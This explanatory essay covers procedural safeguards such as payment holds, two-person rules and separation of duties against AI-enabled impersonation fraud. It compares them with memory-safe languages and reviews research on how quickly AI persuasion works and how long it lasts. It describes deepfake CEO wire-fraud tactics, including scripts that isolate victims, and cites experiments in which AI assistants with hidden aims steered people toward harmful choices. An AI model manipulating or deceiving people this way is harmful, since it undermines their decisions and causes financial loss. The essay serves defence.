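# Procedural safeguards against AI manipulation: cooling-off periods, separation of duties, two-person rules and deliberation delays

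## Removing a class of errors instead of fixing them one at a time

Procedural safeguards against AI manipulation are rules that set who may take a consequential step, how many people must agree to it and how long it must wait before taking effect. Most are much older than AI. Companies require a second signature on a large cheque, consumer law lets a buyer cancel a doorstep sale, and parliaments read a bill several times before passing it. These rules matter for AI because software can now imitate a familiar face or voice and hold a conversation that adjusts to the listener, so a stranger can win over an employee in one call. The rules limit what one persuaded person can do, without trying to change how people think.

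Suppose an accounts clerk at a medium-sized company receives an email about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, followed by a video call. The caller is a computer-generated imitation of the chief executive, built from public recordings, with the right face and voice. The caller says that the deal closes today, that nobody else in the office knows about it, and that the clerk must send two million dollars to an account whose details a lawyer will supply. The clerk has the authority to make the payment and sends the money.

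This example closely resembles an alleged fraud over which US prosecutors announced charges against three people in November 2026. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) sets out the sequence in the indictment. An employee received an email in the chief executive's name requesting help with a confidential transaction. On a phone or video call, AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the image. The employee then spoke to a supposed attorney from a major law firm, who gave instructions for the wire, and the group converted the money into cryptocurrency. The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses for single victims ranging from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to about $11.6 million at a British financial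 technology company. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

### From message to irreversible effect

Five steps lie between the email and the loss:

1. A message reaches the clerk.
2. The clerk comes to believe it.
3. The clerk decides to pay, and to pay without asking anyone.
4. The clerk acts, by entering and approving the transfer.
5. The money moves beyond recovery.

An earlier case shows how someone can come to believe a message they first doubted. In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the design firm Arup received an email in the name of the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing because the email asked for a large transfer to an offshore account, but an invitation to a video meeting with the officer and several colleagues removed the doubt (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The technique was crude, according to the police's account in *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's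 written reply to a legislator in June 2024. They believed that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the officer, so the employee never interacted with the people on the screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about $25.6 million in total, before checking and discovering the fraud (Fortune, 2024).

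The fraud works only if the clerk believes the request and doesn't mention it to a colleague. The fraudsters in the 2026 indictment seem to have worked hardest on preventing such conversations. One defendant kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, says was meant to keep victims from discussing the matter with fellow employees. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa's November 2026 blog post on the indictment, gives an example. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the "lawyer" was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet". An employee who heard this would feel that consulting a colleague meant going behind the chief executive's back.

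In authorised payment fraud, a deceived account holder makes and approves the transfer. A bank's defences against stolen passwords do not catch it, because the employee who logs in and approves the payment is authorised to do so. Nelson Mullins, a US law firm that helps companies recover such payments, warns that every hour makes it more likely that the thief will spread the money across foreign banks and "mule" accounts, whose holders pass stolen funds on. The loss therefore becomes final some time after the transfer, and until then somebody can still prevent it.

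### Where training, detection and procedure each work

Detection is meant to catch a deceptive message, and training is meant to stop people from believing it and perhaps from acting on it. Hong Kong's police recommend both. They advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and watch for oddities in the image, to test the caller with questions, and to telephone to verify any request for money that comes by video or audio recording.

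Such advice has some value. Arup's employee could have exposed a pre-recorded meeting with a single question. But the advice about head movements depends on flaws in the imitation, and those flaws are disappearing. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify. A tool that spots artificial video also can't detect a borrowed name or a well-written script. Brinsa reports that the false lawyers in the 2026 indictment generally used the names of real attorneys at real firms, so an employee who looked one up would have found a genuine person. Attackers can also approach thousands of companies and need to fool only a few clerks.

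The advice to telephone works differently, because if the clerk calls the chief executive on a number from the company's own directory, the quality of the imitation doesn't matter. This is a separate-channel check: confirming a request through contact details obtained independently of that request. But a clerk who already believes the caller has no reason to follow the advice, and the script provides a reason not to. If the payment system requires the check before it releases any money, the check no longer depends on the clerk being suspicious.

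The general advantage of procedures is that they apply to the act and its effect, so they work whether or not anybody has recognised the manipulation. Brinsa describes an example from the indictment. In October 2024 the group allegedly deceived an employee of a New York investment bank into authorising a wire, in pursuit of about $2.85 million, and the bank's back office stopped it. A month later the same routine succeeded at the Rhode Island bank. The filing does not explain why the back office stopped the New York wire, so we cannot credit a particular rule; a colleague may have had a hunch. Still, if the account is right, a fraud can fail even after the persuasion has succeeded, provided that someone later in the process has the power to hold the money.

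Software can also provide a check at this step. Baptiste Collot, head of the payment security company Trustpair, told Fortune (2024) that automatically checking whether a bank account belongs to the named vendor can work even when a deepfake has fooled the employee. Collot sells such checks, but his reasoning is sound because the comparison uses nothing that the caller said. The check does need a reliable record to compare the account with, which a company may lack for a law firm it has never paid before.

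The drawback is that a procedure delays honest requests as well as false ones. A real chief executive whose deal closes today must wait too. Brinsa adds that an employee who holds a wire transfer needs to know that the company will support the decision even if the caller turns out to be the boss. Without that assurance, the employee will treat the rule as one more obstacle to an urgent deal.

### Persuasion and manipulation

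The false chief executive is a plain case of manipulation. Much AI influence is less plain, and a designer needs to know what the word covers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start from influence in general. Coercion works through threats or incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It has two forms:

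- Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental short cuts), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of it.

For designing safeguards, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that works by deception, pressure or exploiting biases instead of by reasons and evidence.

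Some philosophers count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional and covert, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the recipient. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, likewise define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant them to. They cite Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had no wish to produce that belief. A safeguard that required proof of intent would miss such cases.

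Even with good definitions, the border between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to enforce. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. An enforcer can't classify a message by whether it appeals to emotion, because sound reasoning often takes feelings into account. The wording isn't enough either, because El-Sayed and colleagues count a valid argument as manipulation if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow. The same text can therefore be rational persuasion for an engineer and manipulation for the engineer's neighbour. An enforcer would have to judge how a message affected a particular person's thinking, and in the clerk's case would have to do so before the money left.

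Judging manipulation by its result is also difficult. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation always does to a person's autonomy, from outcome harm, which may or may not follow and which honest persuasion can also cause. For example, someone may accept good arguments for a healthier diet and end up with an eating disorder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in its tests of AI models. It assesses process by manipulative cues in the model's output and uses changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome.

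El-Sayed and colleagues prefer remedies aimed at the process of manipulation, such as classifiers that flag manipulative text, partly because outcomes depend so much on context. For example, advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. These remedies work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, and a fraudster will not. Burtell and Woodside examined four other responses (prohibition, labelling AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies) and judged that none would be airtight.

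The objection about context is much weaker against procedures, because they target outcomes, and an institution can often specify a bad outcome in advance. A company does not need a theory of autonomy to know that it does not want two million dollars sent to an unverified account. But procedures only work where an institution can check a decision before it takes effect. If a chatbot talks a user into a harmful diet, there is usually no such check. Even where a procedure does apply, it prevents the loss but not the process harm, because the clerk handling the payment has still been deceived.

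### Single faults and common causes

A class of errors is a set of faults that share one cause, so removing the cause prevents all of them. Programmers can correct faulty lines one at a time as they are reported, or they can change their tools so that nobody can make that kind of mistake again. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, remove a whole class of errors by letting a program read or write only the memory it is entitled to use at that moment.

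Defences against impersonation have mostly addressed one kind of fraud at a time. *Deepfake of CEO's voice used to steal thousands in U.K. cybercrime* (Holmes, 2019) describes a 2019 fraud in which an imitation of a chief executive's voice obtained $243,000. Arup's loss came through a video meeting. The fraud alleged in the 2026 indictment involved an electronic signature service and a false lawyer. A company that responded to each case separately would have taught its staff to distrust voices on the telephone, then faces on a screen, then outside counsel, without preparing them for the next method. All these frauds were possible because one employee, once persuaded, could send the money before anyone else had checked the request.

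A rule that removes the cause of a class of errors can guarantee a result whatever the attacker does, as long as the rule is enforced. For example, "No payment above $50,000 reaches a new account within 24 hours of the request" holds even against imitations that nobody has invented yet. The payment may still be fraudulent, however, and the 24 hours help only if somebody uses them to check. Enforcement matters just as much, because an attacker who cannot defeat the rule may persuade a manager to waive it or look for a route it does not cover.

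### Four procedures

Four kinds of rule recur in the institutions that have faced this problem. Each would have changed the clerk's afternoon in a different way.

- A cooling-off period gives people time to stop or reverse an act. It can be a hold, in which the transfer waits for a day and the company can cancel it, or a right to withdraw, in which the transfer takes effect at once and the company can undo it for some days afterwards.
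- Separation of duties divides a task into steps that different people must carry out. The clerk enters the payment, and a colleague who never spoke to the caller confirms the receiving account and releases the money.
- A two-person rule requires two qualified people to agree to the same act before it can happen. The clerk and the finance director must both approve the transfer, and either of them can refuse.
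- A deliberation delay sets a minimum time, often with fixed stages, between a proposal and a group's binding decision. If an acquisition needs the board's consent, the directors receive the papers a week before they vote, however urgent the chief executive on the screen makes it sound.

These rules rely on different weaknesses in the attack. A hold helps if the clerk's conviction fades or new information arrives before the time runs out. A second approver helps if the attacker has not persuaded that person as well. AI can make both conditions harder to meet. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a model can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, and that over long interactions it can move a person in steps too small to notice. A belief formed over months of conversation may easily survive a day's wait, and the same software can also call the second approver. It is uncertain how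 far such persuasion has spread. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by Inside Privacy, finds measurable changes of belief in experiments but little evidence so far of manipulation at scale. Anyone writing the clerk's payment rules needs to know which guarantees these procedures can give, and against which kinds of AI persuasion.

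## What memory-safe languages guarantee, and what carries over to institutions

Memory-safe programming languages are a precise example of a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker does. A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells, and finds each piece of data by its cell number, or address. Most operating systems and web browsers were written in C and C++, older languages that let a program use an address without checking that it is allowed to. Many of the most serious security flaws come from this missing check.

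### Two memory faults and how languages prevent them

A buffer overflow occurs when a program reads or writes past the end of the space it reserved. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in four other countries compare it to asking for item 11 on a list of ten. Suppose a website sets aside eight cells for each visitor's name:

1. The program reserves cells 100 to 107 for the name. Cell 108 happens to hold a 0, which means that the visitor is not an administrator.
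2. An attacker submits a name of nine characters, the last of which the computer stores as a 1.
3. The program copies the name without comparing its length with the space available, so the ninth character lands in cell 108.
4. The program later reads cell 108, finds a 1 and gives the attacker an administrator's powers.

A use-after-free occurs when a program goes on using cells that it has already given up:

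1. The program stores a customer's record in cells 200 to 207, and two parts of the program keep the address.
2. One part finishes with the record and frees the cells for other uses.
3. The program puts a message from an attacker there.
4. The other part goes to address 200 and treats the attacker's message as the customer's record.

Competent programmers make this mistake. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article about Google's experience, describes a developer who notices that a program never frees certain cells and adds an instruction to free them. Other code, which the developer did not write and may never have seen, still uses those cells. A well-known set of rules for C includes "Do not access freed memory", but obeying that rule can require knowledge of the whole program.

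Memory-safe languages stop the overflow with a bounds check. A list in C is little more than an address, so the program has no length to check a position against. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) shows how a simplified list works in Rust, a memory-safe language for operating systems and similar software. The list stores its length beside its address. Each time the program accesses an item, the list's code compares the position with the length and stops the program if the position is too high. On the website, the ninth character would fail the check. The attacker could still interrupt the service but could not become an administrator. The comparison takes a little time, which Kern considers negligible in most cases.

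Java and Go prevent the use-after-free with garbage collection. Programmers don't free memory themselves, because software that comes with the language does it for them. That software frees cells only when no part of the program still refers to them, so cells 200 to 207 would stay reserved until both parts had finished.

Rust gets the same result by checking the program before it runs. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner is done with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but either any number of them may read it at once or a single one may change it. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into a program the computer can run, checks that all borrowing ends before the owner frees the memory. If the second part of the example could still hold address 200 after that, the compiler would reject the program, so it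 would never run and couldn't be attacked.

Kern calls a program safe from a set of faults if "no possible execution" exhibits them, even when an attacker chooses the inputs. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the cases somebody tried. A memory-safe language checks each memory access as it happens or proves beforehand that none can go wrong, so it can establish this for memory faults.

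### Patches, searches and obstacles

The software industry spent decades on other remedies, which Google described in September 2024 as three generations: repairing flaws after somebody reports them, adding obstacles that make flaws harder to exploit, and searching for flaws before attackers find them. A repair leaves users exposed until it reaches them, and the next flaw needs another repair. Searching often means fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of invalid or random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing misses some flaws even in software that testers have worked on for years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that is among the most thoroughly tested software in the world.

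Training programmers to be careful helps less than one might hope. Kern gives an example in which a careful programmer writes a C program that adds two non-negative numbers to get a position in a list. The program then checks that the sum is not negative, because a sum too large for the computer's number format can wrap round to a negative value. But the C standard lets a compiler assume that such an overflow never happens, so a widely used compiler deletes the check as unnecessary, and the finished program reads far outside the list.

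Obstacles make an attack harder but leave the flaw in place. Some systems mark part of memory as data that the processor must not run as instructions, so attackers began combining fragments of the program's own code instead. Others rearrange the layout of memory each time a program starts. CISA and its partners note that attackers commonly get around this by making the program reveal its memory addresses.

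Carlini and colleagues observe that language models get through tedious steps quickly, so a defence that relies mainly on friction may become much weaker, while a hard barrier remains useful. They class the shuffled layout of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, as a hard barrier. Yet they also describe the model using one flaw to discover the layout and another to write to the right place, which shows that a hard barrier works only while nothing else in the system reveals what it hides.

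Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) applies the distinction to whole organisations. It classes login codes sent by text message and limits on the number of attempts as friction. It favours controls that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a physical device and "network paths that do not exist".

### Android's results

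Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory-safety faults made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 Google put the share at 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall merely because other faults became more common.

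Google did not run a controlled experiment. Its engineers were also making the older code safer, which the company says may have contributed. The published shares end with 2025. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that total does not show how many involved memory.

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, but the number of vulnerabilities fell because flaws cluster in new or recently changed code. Developers find and fix the flaws in older code, and the number left shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each year. If the average flaw survives for L years, the fraction remaining after t years is e^(−t/L). Google's simulation used an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which leaves e^(−2), or about 14%, of flaws after five years. At that rate, new code has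 about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google calculates a ratio of 3.4 from the longer lifetimes in a large study of open-source software.

A program with 300 undiscovered flaws would therefore have about 40 left after five years, if developers added no new ones and flaws survived 2.5 years on average. A real transition is slower because developers keep writing some unsafe code. Even so, the number of memory-safety flaws in Google's simulation dropped significantly while the total amount of unsafe code grew.

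The decline depends on people continuing to find and fix old flaws, and some flaws last far longer than average. Carlini and colleagues report a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++, which Vander Stoep describes as a more than thousandfold reduction.

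This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw, and because Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if Android's Rust contained five such flaws instead of one, the density would be one per million lines, still a thousandth of the older figure.

### Where the guarantee stops

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Gaynor points out in *Defining the memory safe problem* that programming languages do not address logic vulnerabilities, in which a program breaks its specification or security rules without misusing memory. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's model found many of these, including ways for strangers to give themselves administrator privileges. A payment program written entirely in safe Rust will send two million dollars to a fraudster if an authorised clerk instructs it to.

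Old code is another limit, though a less rigid one than it was. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), researchers translated C programs with little manual work. Attacks that had corrupted memory in the originals no longer did so in the translations, which ran normally, exited or failed in a less dangerous way. Two flaws that let an attacker crash the program survived, because safe Rust can also run out of memory when a function keeps calling itself.

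The most important limit for institutions is the permitted exception. An operating system has to communicate with hardware and older C libraries, and the Rust compiler cannot verify those operations. Rust allows them inside blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe". *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) lists the five extra operations that unsafe code may perform, including following a raw address and calling another unsafe function. Rust's ordinary checks still apply inside the block, but the programmer must ensure that the extra operations are safe. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

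In 2025 one of these exceptions nearly caused Android's first memory-safety vulnerability in Rust. Google's engineers found a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. They fixed it before any public release and gave it a vulnerability number, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get high priority. Vander Stoep reports that attackers could not have exploited the flaw on devices with Android's default memory allocator, the software that gives programs memory. The allocator uses an older kind of defence than Rust's, placing guard pages, which no program may touch, around certain areas of memory. The overflow ran into a guard page and crashed the program instead of silently overwriting other data. The crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers' response. Google has since corrected the report.

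A faulty exception can also affect programs that contain no unsafe code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from ssh2, a Rust library that passes requests to an older C library. One of its functions returns text stored in memory that the C library frees the next time a program calls the function. A program that calls the function twice and then prints the first text reads freed memory. The compiler accepts this program because the Rust library's code does not declare that the second call makes the first text invalid.

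Momeu and Sen used AI agents to search 16 widely used Rust libraries and found 225 bugs that could lead to undefined behaviour, the category that includes memory errors. A single function with such a bug voids Rust's guarantee for every program that uses it.

Unsafe code seems to account for nearly all of Rust's memory faults. Paaßen and Davi (2026), in *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, count more than 900 known security problems in Rust libraries, of which at least 230 are memory-safety bugs in unsafe code. They cite two studies in which every vulnerability depended on unsafe code. Writing software in Rust is therefore not a complete assurance of safety, but auditors can focus on the unsafe code.

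Keeping exceptions rare takes continual work. *Tock* (2026) recounts the history of an operating system written in Rust. Its kernel grew a great deal over a decade while the amount of unsafe code stayed steady, which its developers attribute to continuous maintenance. They wish they had provided more wrappers around unsafe operations, so that contributors would have had less reason to write their own.

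### A checklist for any procedure

Google's engineers have applied the same method to other faults. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and the website passes them to its database as if they were its own. Programmers used to follow complicated rules for cleaning up such text. One of Google's internal databases now accepts only queries of a special type, and the tool that builds those queries has no function for adding arbitrary text. If a developer forgets the rules, the program does not compile. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes SQL injection as "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

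The article extends the argument to engineers who set up servers by hand. Nobody can keep a perfectly accurate picture of a complicated system in mind, so even a careful engineer can change the wrong machine, though colleagues may blame carelessness. A clerk on a call with someone impersonating the chief executive is in a worse position, because somebody is deliberately misleading the clerk. Five tests for a procedure follow from the software example.

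1. **Its designer can state the guarantee exactly.** "Staff will treat large payments with caution" promises nothing that an auditor could check. An auditor can check the 24-hour rule for payments above $50,000 to new accounts.
2. **A mechanism enforces it, not vigilance.** The payment system has to withhold the money. A rule in the staff handbook depends on the clerk remembering it at the moment when an attacker is working hardest to make it seem irrelevant.
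3. **It is the default.** Gaynor defines a memory-unsafe language by what it allows by default, which is why Rust counts as safe although it permits unsafe blocks. A hold should likewise apply unless somebody removes it. If the clerk has to request the hold, it will not protect a clerk who trusts the caller.
4. **Exceptions are few and visible.** *Vx* (2026), the description of a new programming language, requires that any code which can still contain the faults "must be marked and small". For a company, this means that each exception has a named approver and a recorded reason, and that an auditor can read the whole list.
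5. **It does not weaken as the attacker gets cleverer.** A bounds check treats a clumsy input and a brilliant one alike. Advice to listen for an odd voice fails this test.

The separate-channel check passes the fifth test, but it fails the second and third if it is only advice. It passes those too if the payment system does not release money until a second employee has recorded the call, although the system cannot verify that the call took place.

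### Testing the analogy

The comparison depends on the faults sharing a cause that a rule can remove. This is largely true of authorised payment fraud, since the cases described earlier all depended on one persuaded employee being able to complete a payment alone. A rule that removes this power does not stop a fraudster who persuades two employees, just as memory safety does not prevent logic errors.

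The analogy is weakest on enforcement. An attacker can't persuade a compiler to ignore an overflow by calling it urgent and confidential, but can try this on the people who run a company's procedure. They include the director who gives the second approval, the administrator who can change the payment limits and the executive who can tell both of them to hurry. Attacking a Rust program usually requires finding an unsafe block that already exists, but an attacker can telephone a company and ask for a new exception, so overrides need their own design.

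Payment software can handle part of the enforcement. Its count of approvals and hours doesn't depend on the caller's story, and in that respect it resembles a compiler. But a person still sets the limits and decides who may approve, so the guarantee is only as strong as the protection of those settings. If a company lets one administrator change them, an attacker can manipulate the administrator instead of the clerk.

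Bounds checks and payment controls also differ in what they can test. A bounds check compares a position with a length, and the computer holds both numbers, so the answer is always right. The corresponding condition for a payment would be that the company, knowing the facts, wants to make it, which no payment system can test. It can test whether 24 hours have passed and whether two people have approved, but the designer has to hope that a deceived person will discover the truth in that time or that the second person will notice something wrong. How often this happens can only be found by measurement.

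Institutions also cannot expect their safeguards to save time, as Rust has at Google. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes there spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. A hold on payments delays every honest payment it covers, and some delays are dangerous. Anthropic warns, for example, that a two-week approval process for urgent software repairs is a security risk. A language can check every memory access in a program, but if a company held every payment for a day, its staff would soon look for ways around the rule.

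Android's experience with new code suggests how to narrow the scope of safeguards, though only part of the reasoning carries over. Old code becomes safer because developers keep finding and fixing its flaws, but a company's habit of letting one person send money does not become safer with age. The accounts the company pays are a better parallel, since an account that a supplier has used for years without complaint is less likely to belong to a fraudster than one added this morning. A hold on payments to new or recently changed accounts would probably cover much of the danger without delaying most payments.

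If its settings are protected, a rule of this kind can guarantee that no one person can send this money today, but not that no one is deceived. The clerk may believe the false chief executive for the full 24 hours and let the payment go through the next morning. The hold prevents a transfer today but only makes one tomorrow less likely, and how much less likely depends on how long the clerk's belief lasts.

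## Measure how fast AI persuasion works and how long it lasts

Anyone choosing the length of a hold needs to know how quickly a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or do, and how much of that change remains when the hold ends. Researchers have measured the speed well, mostly in experiments on political opinion, but they know much less about what happens in the first day after the conversation.

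### What a few minutes of conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for one side of an issue from a list of 707. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

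The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction they tried. In the most persuasive setups, however, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

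Views about well-known politicians move less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 people took part and that the effect on candidate preference was 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The largest reported shift was 3.9 points, among likely Trump voters who spent about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Stated voting intentions shifted by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States but by 8 to 10 in Canada, where Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment around the 2025 election.

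A conversation with an AI can also lead people to act straight away. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, in which AI models asked participants to sign real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

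Speed is part of the reason AI persuades so well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled or professional persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The models changed opinions more than either professional canvassers or debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

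The researchers then restricted some models to writing at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The unrestricted models had moved opinion 4.1 points more than debaters who had trained against the AI, but the restricted models had no such lead. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which probably explains much of the difference, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each mattered. A company could impose a similar limit on its own chatbot, but a fraudster will not. Even the restricted models persuaded as well as the trained debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points.

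### What remains after weeks and months

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The persuasive effect was still 36% of its original size for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

Suppose a conversation moves clerks' opinions by an average of 10 points, and 40% of the shift remains after a month. If a company held a payment for that month, an average shift of 4 points would still remain. The risk depends on how that shift is distributed among the clerks, which the average doesn't show. Every clerk might keep 4 points, which might be too little to make any of them pay. Or four in ten might keep the full 10 points while the rest return to their earlier view, in which case four in ten would still pay.

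The voter experiment gives a similar but less certain figure. Lin and colleagues compared each participant's change of preference just after the conversation with their change more than a month later, and estimated that about a third of the initial change had lasted. Some participants never returned for the second survey. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the figure would be about a quarter. A more direct test compares the people who talked with the Harris chatbot with those who talked with the Trump one. At follow-up, 26% of the difference in their candidate preferences remained, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from zero.

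The longest follow-up shows much more decay. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had argued with AI models, canvassers and debaters five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again. The effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

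The follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and slowly later. If a shift lost 60% of its size every month, only 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it is a reason not to assume that persuasion decays at a constant rate, as Google assumed for software flaws.

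How much persuasion fades in the first day matters for short holds. If it fades at a constant rate, a 10-point shift that will be 4 points in a month is still 9.7 points after one day, so a 24-hour hold would achieve almost nothing by itself. If most of the loss happens overnight, the shift could be close to 4 points by the next morning. The monthly figures fit either case. After the surveys taken straight after the conversation, none of these studies measured the shift again for at least two weeks.

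Two studies from 2026 measured effects about two weeks after the conversation, and neither gives much reason to expect time alone to undo persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement were still present after 14 to 16 days, although the study began with only 53 people and 47 returned. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether an AI-led conversation could make 400 participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The measured effect was the same size after 14 days as on the first day. Given the uncertainty, the true effect could have shrunk by nearly half, but it clearly did not disappear. The effects of a conversation that encourages people to reflect may also last longer than those of one that argues at them.

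The clerk's belief may last longer than any of these. People have usually held their political opinions for years, and after a chatbot shifts those opinions, friends and news reports shift them back. The clerk had no earlier belief about whether the chief executive would phone that afternoon, so unless something contradicts the call, the clerk will probably still believe the next day that it came from the chief executive.

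### Pressure and changed belief

Holds are much better suited to countering pressure than changed beliefs. Pressure gets a person to act now, and it depends on a deadline, a demand for secrecy or a persuader who stays in touch. A changed belief needs none of these and remains after the call has ended and the person has slept. The false chief executive uses both, convincing the clerk that the acquisition is real and discouraging the clerk from checking by claiming that it closes today.

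The petition experiments suggest that being good at changing people's minds is different from being good at getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the other. The correlations between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it produced were close to zero (0.05 and 0.18). With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But supplying facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, increased signatures the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that could use every technique increased them by 23.7 points. The techniques included getting people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

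The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A clerk who believes the caller is the chief executive is in much the same position. Most employees already want to help their employer, so the caller only has to get the clerk to act, without changing the clerk's values.

The best evidence on whether an urge to act lasts as long as a change of opinion comes from a test of charitable giving in the contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking with an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either conversation.

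This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a delay, but it is weak evidence for a one-day delay. The participants also made a new decision about new money, whereas a payment hold releases the original payment unless somebody cancels it. A clerk whose enthusiasm has faded may still let the payment go through.

Manipulation also doesn't always feel like pressure. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, about either money or emotional conflicts. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, which participants rated before and after the conversation.

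In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. The paper reports the helpful assistant's rate as 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results, but the gap is large either way. The psychological tactics made little difference to how often people chose harmful options.

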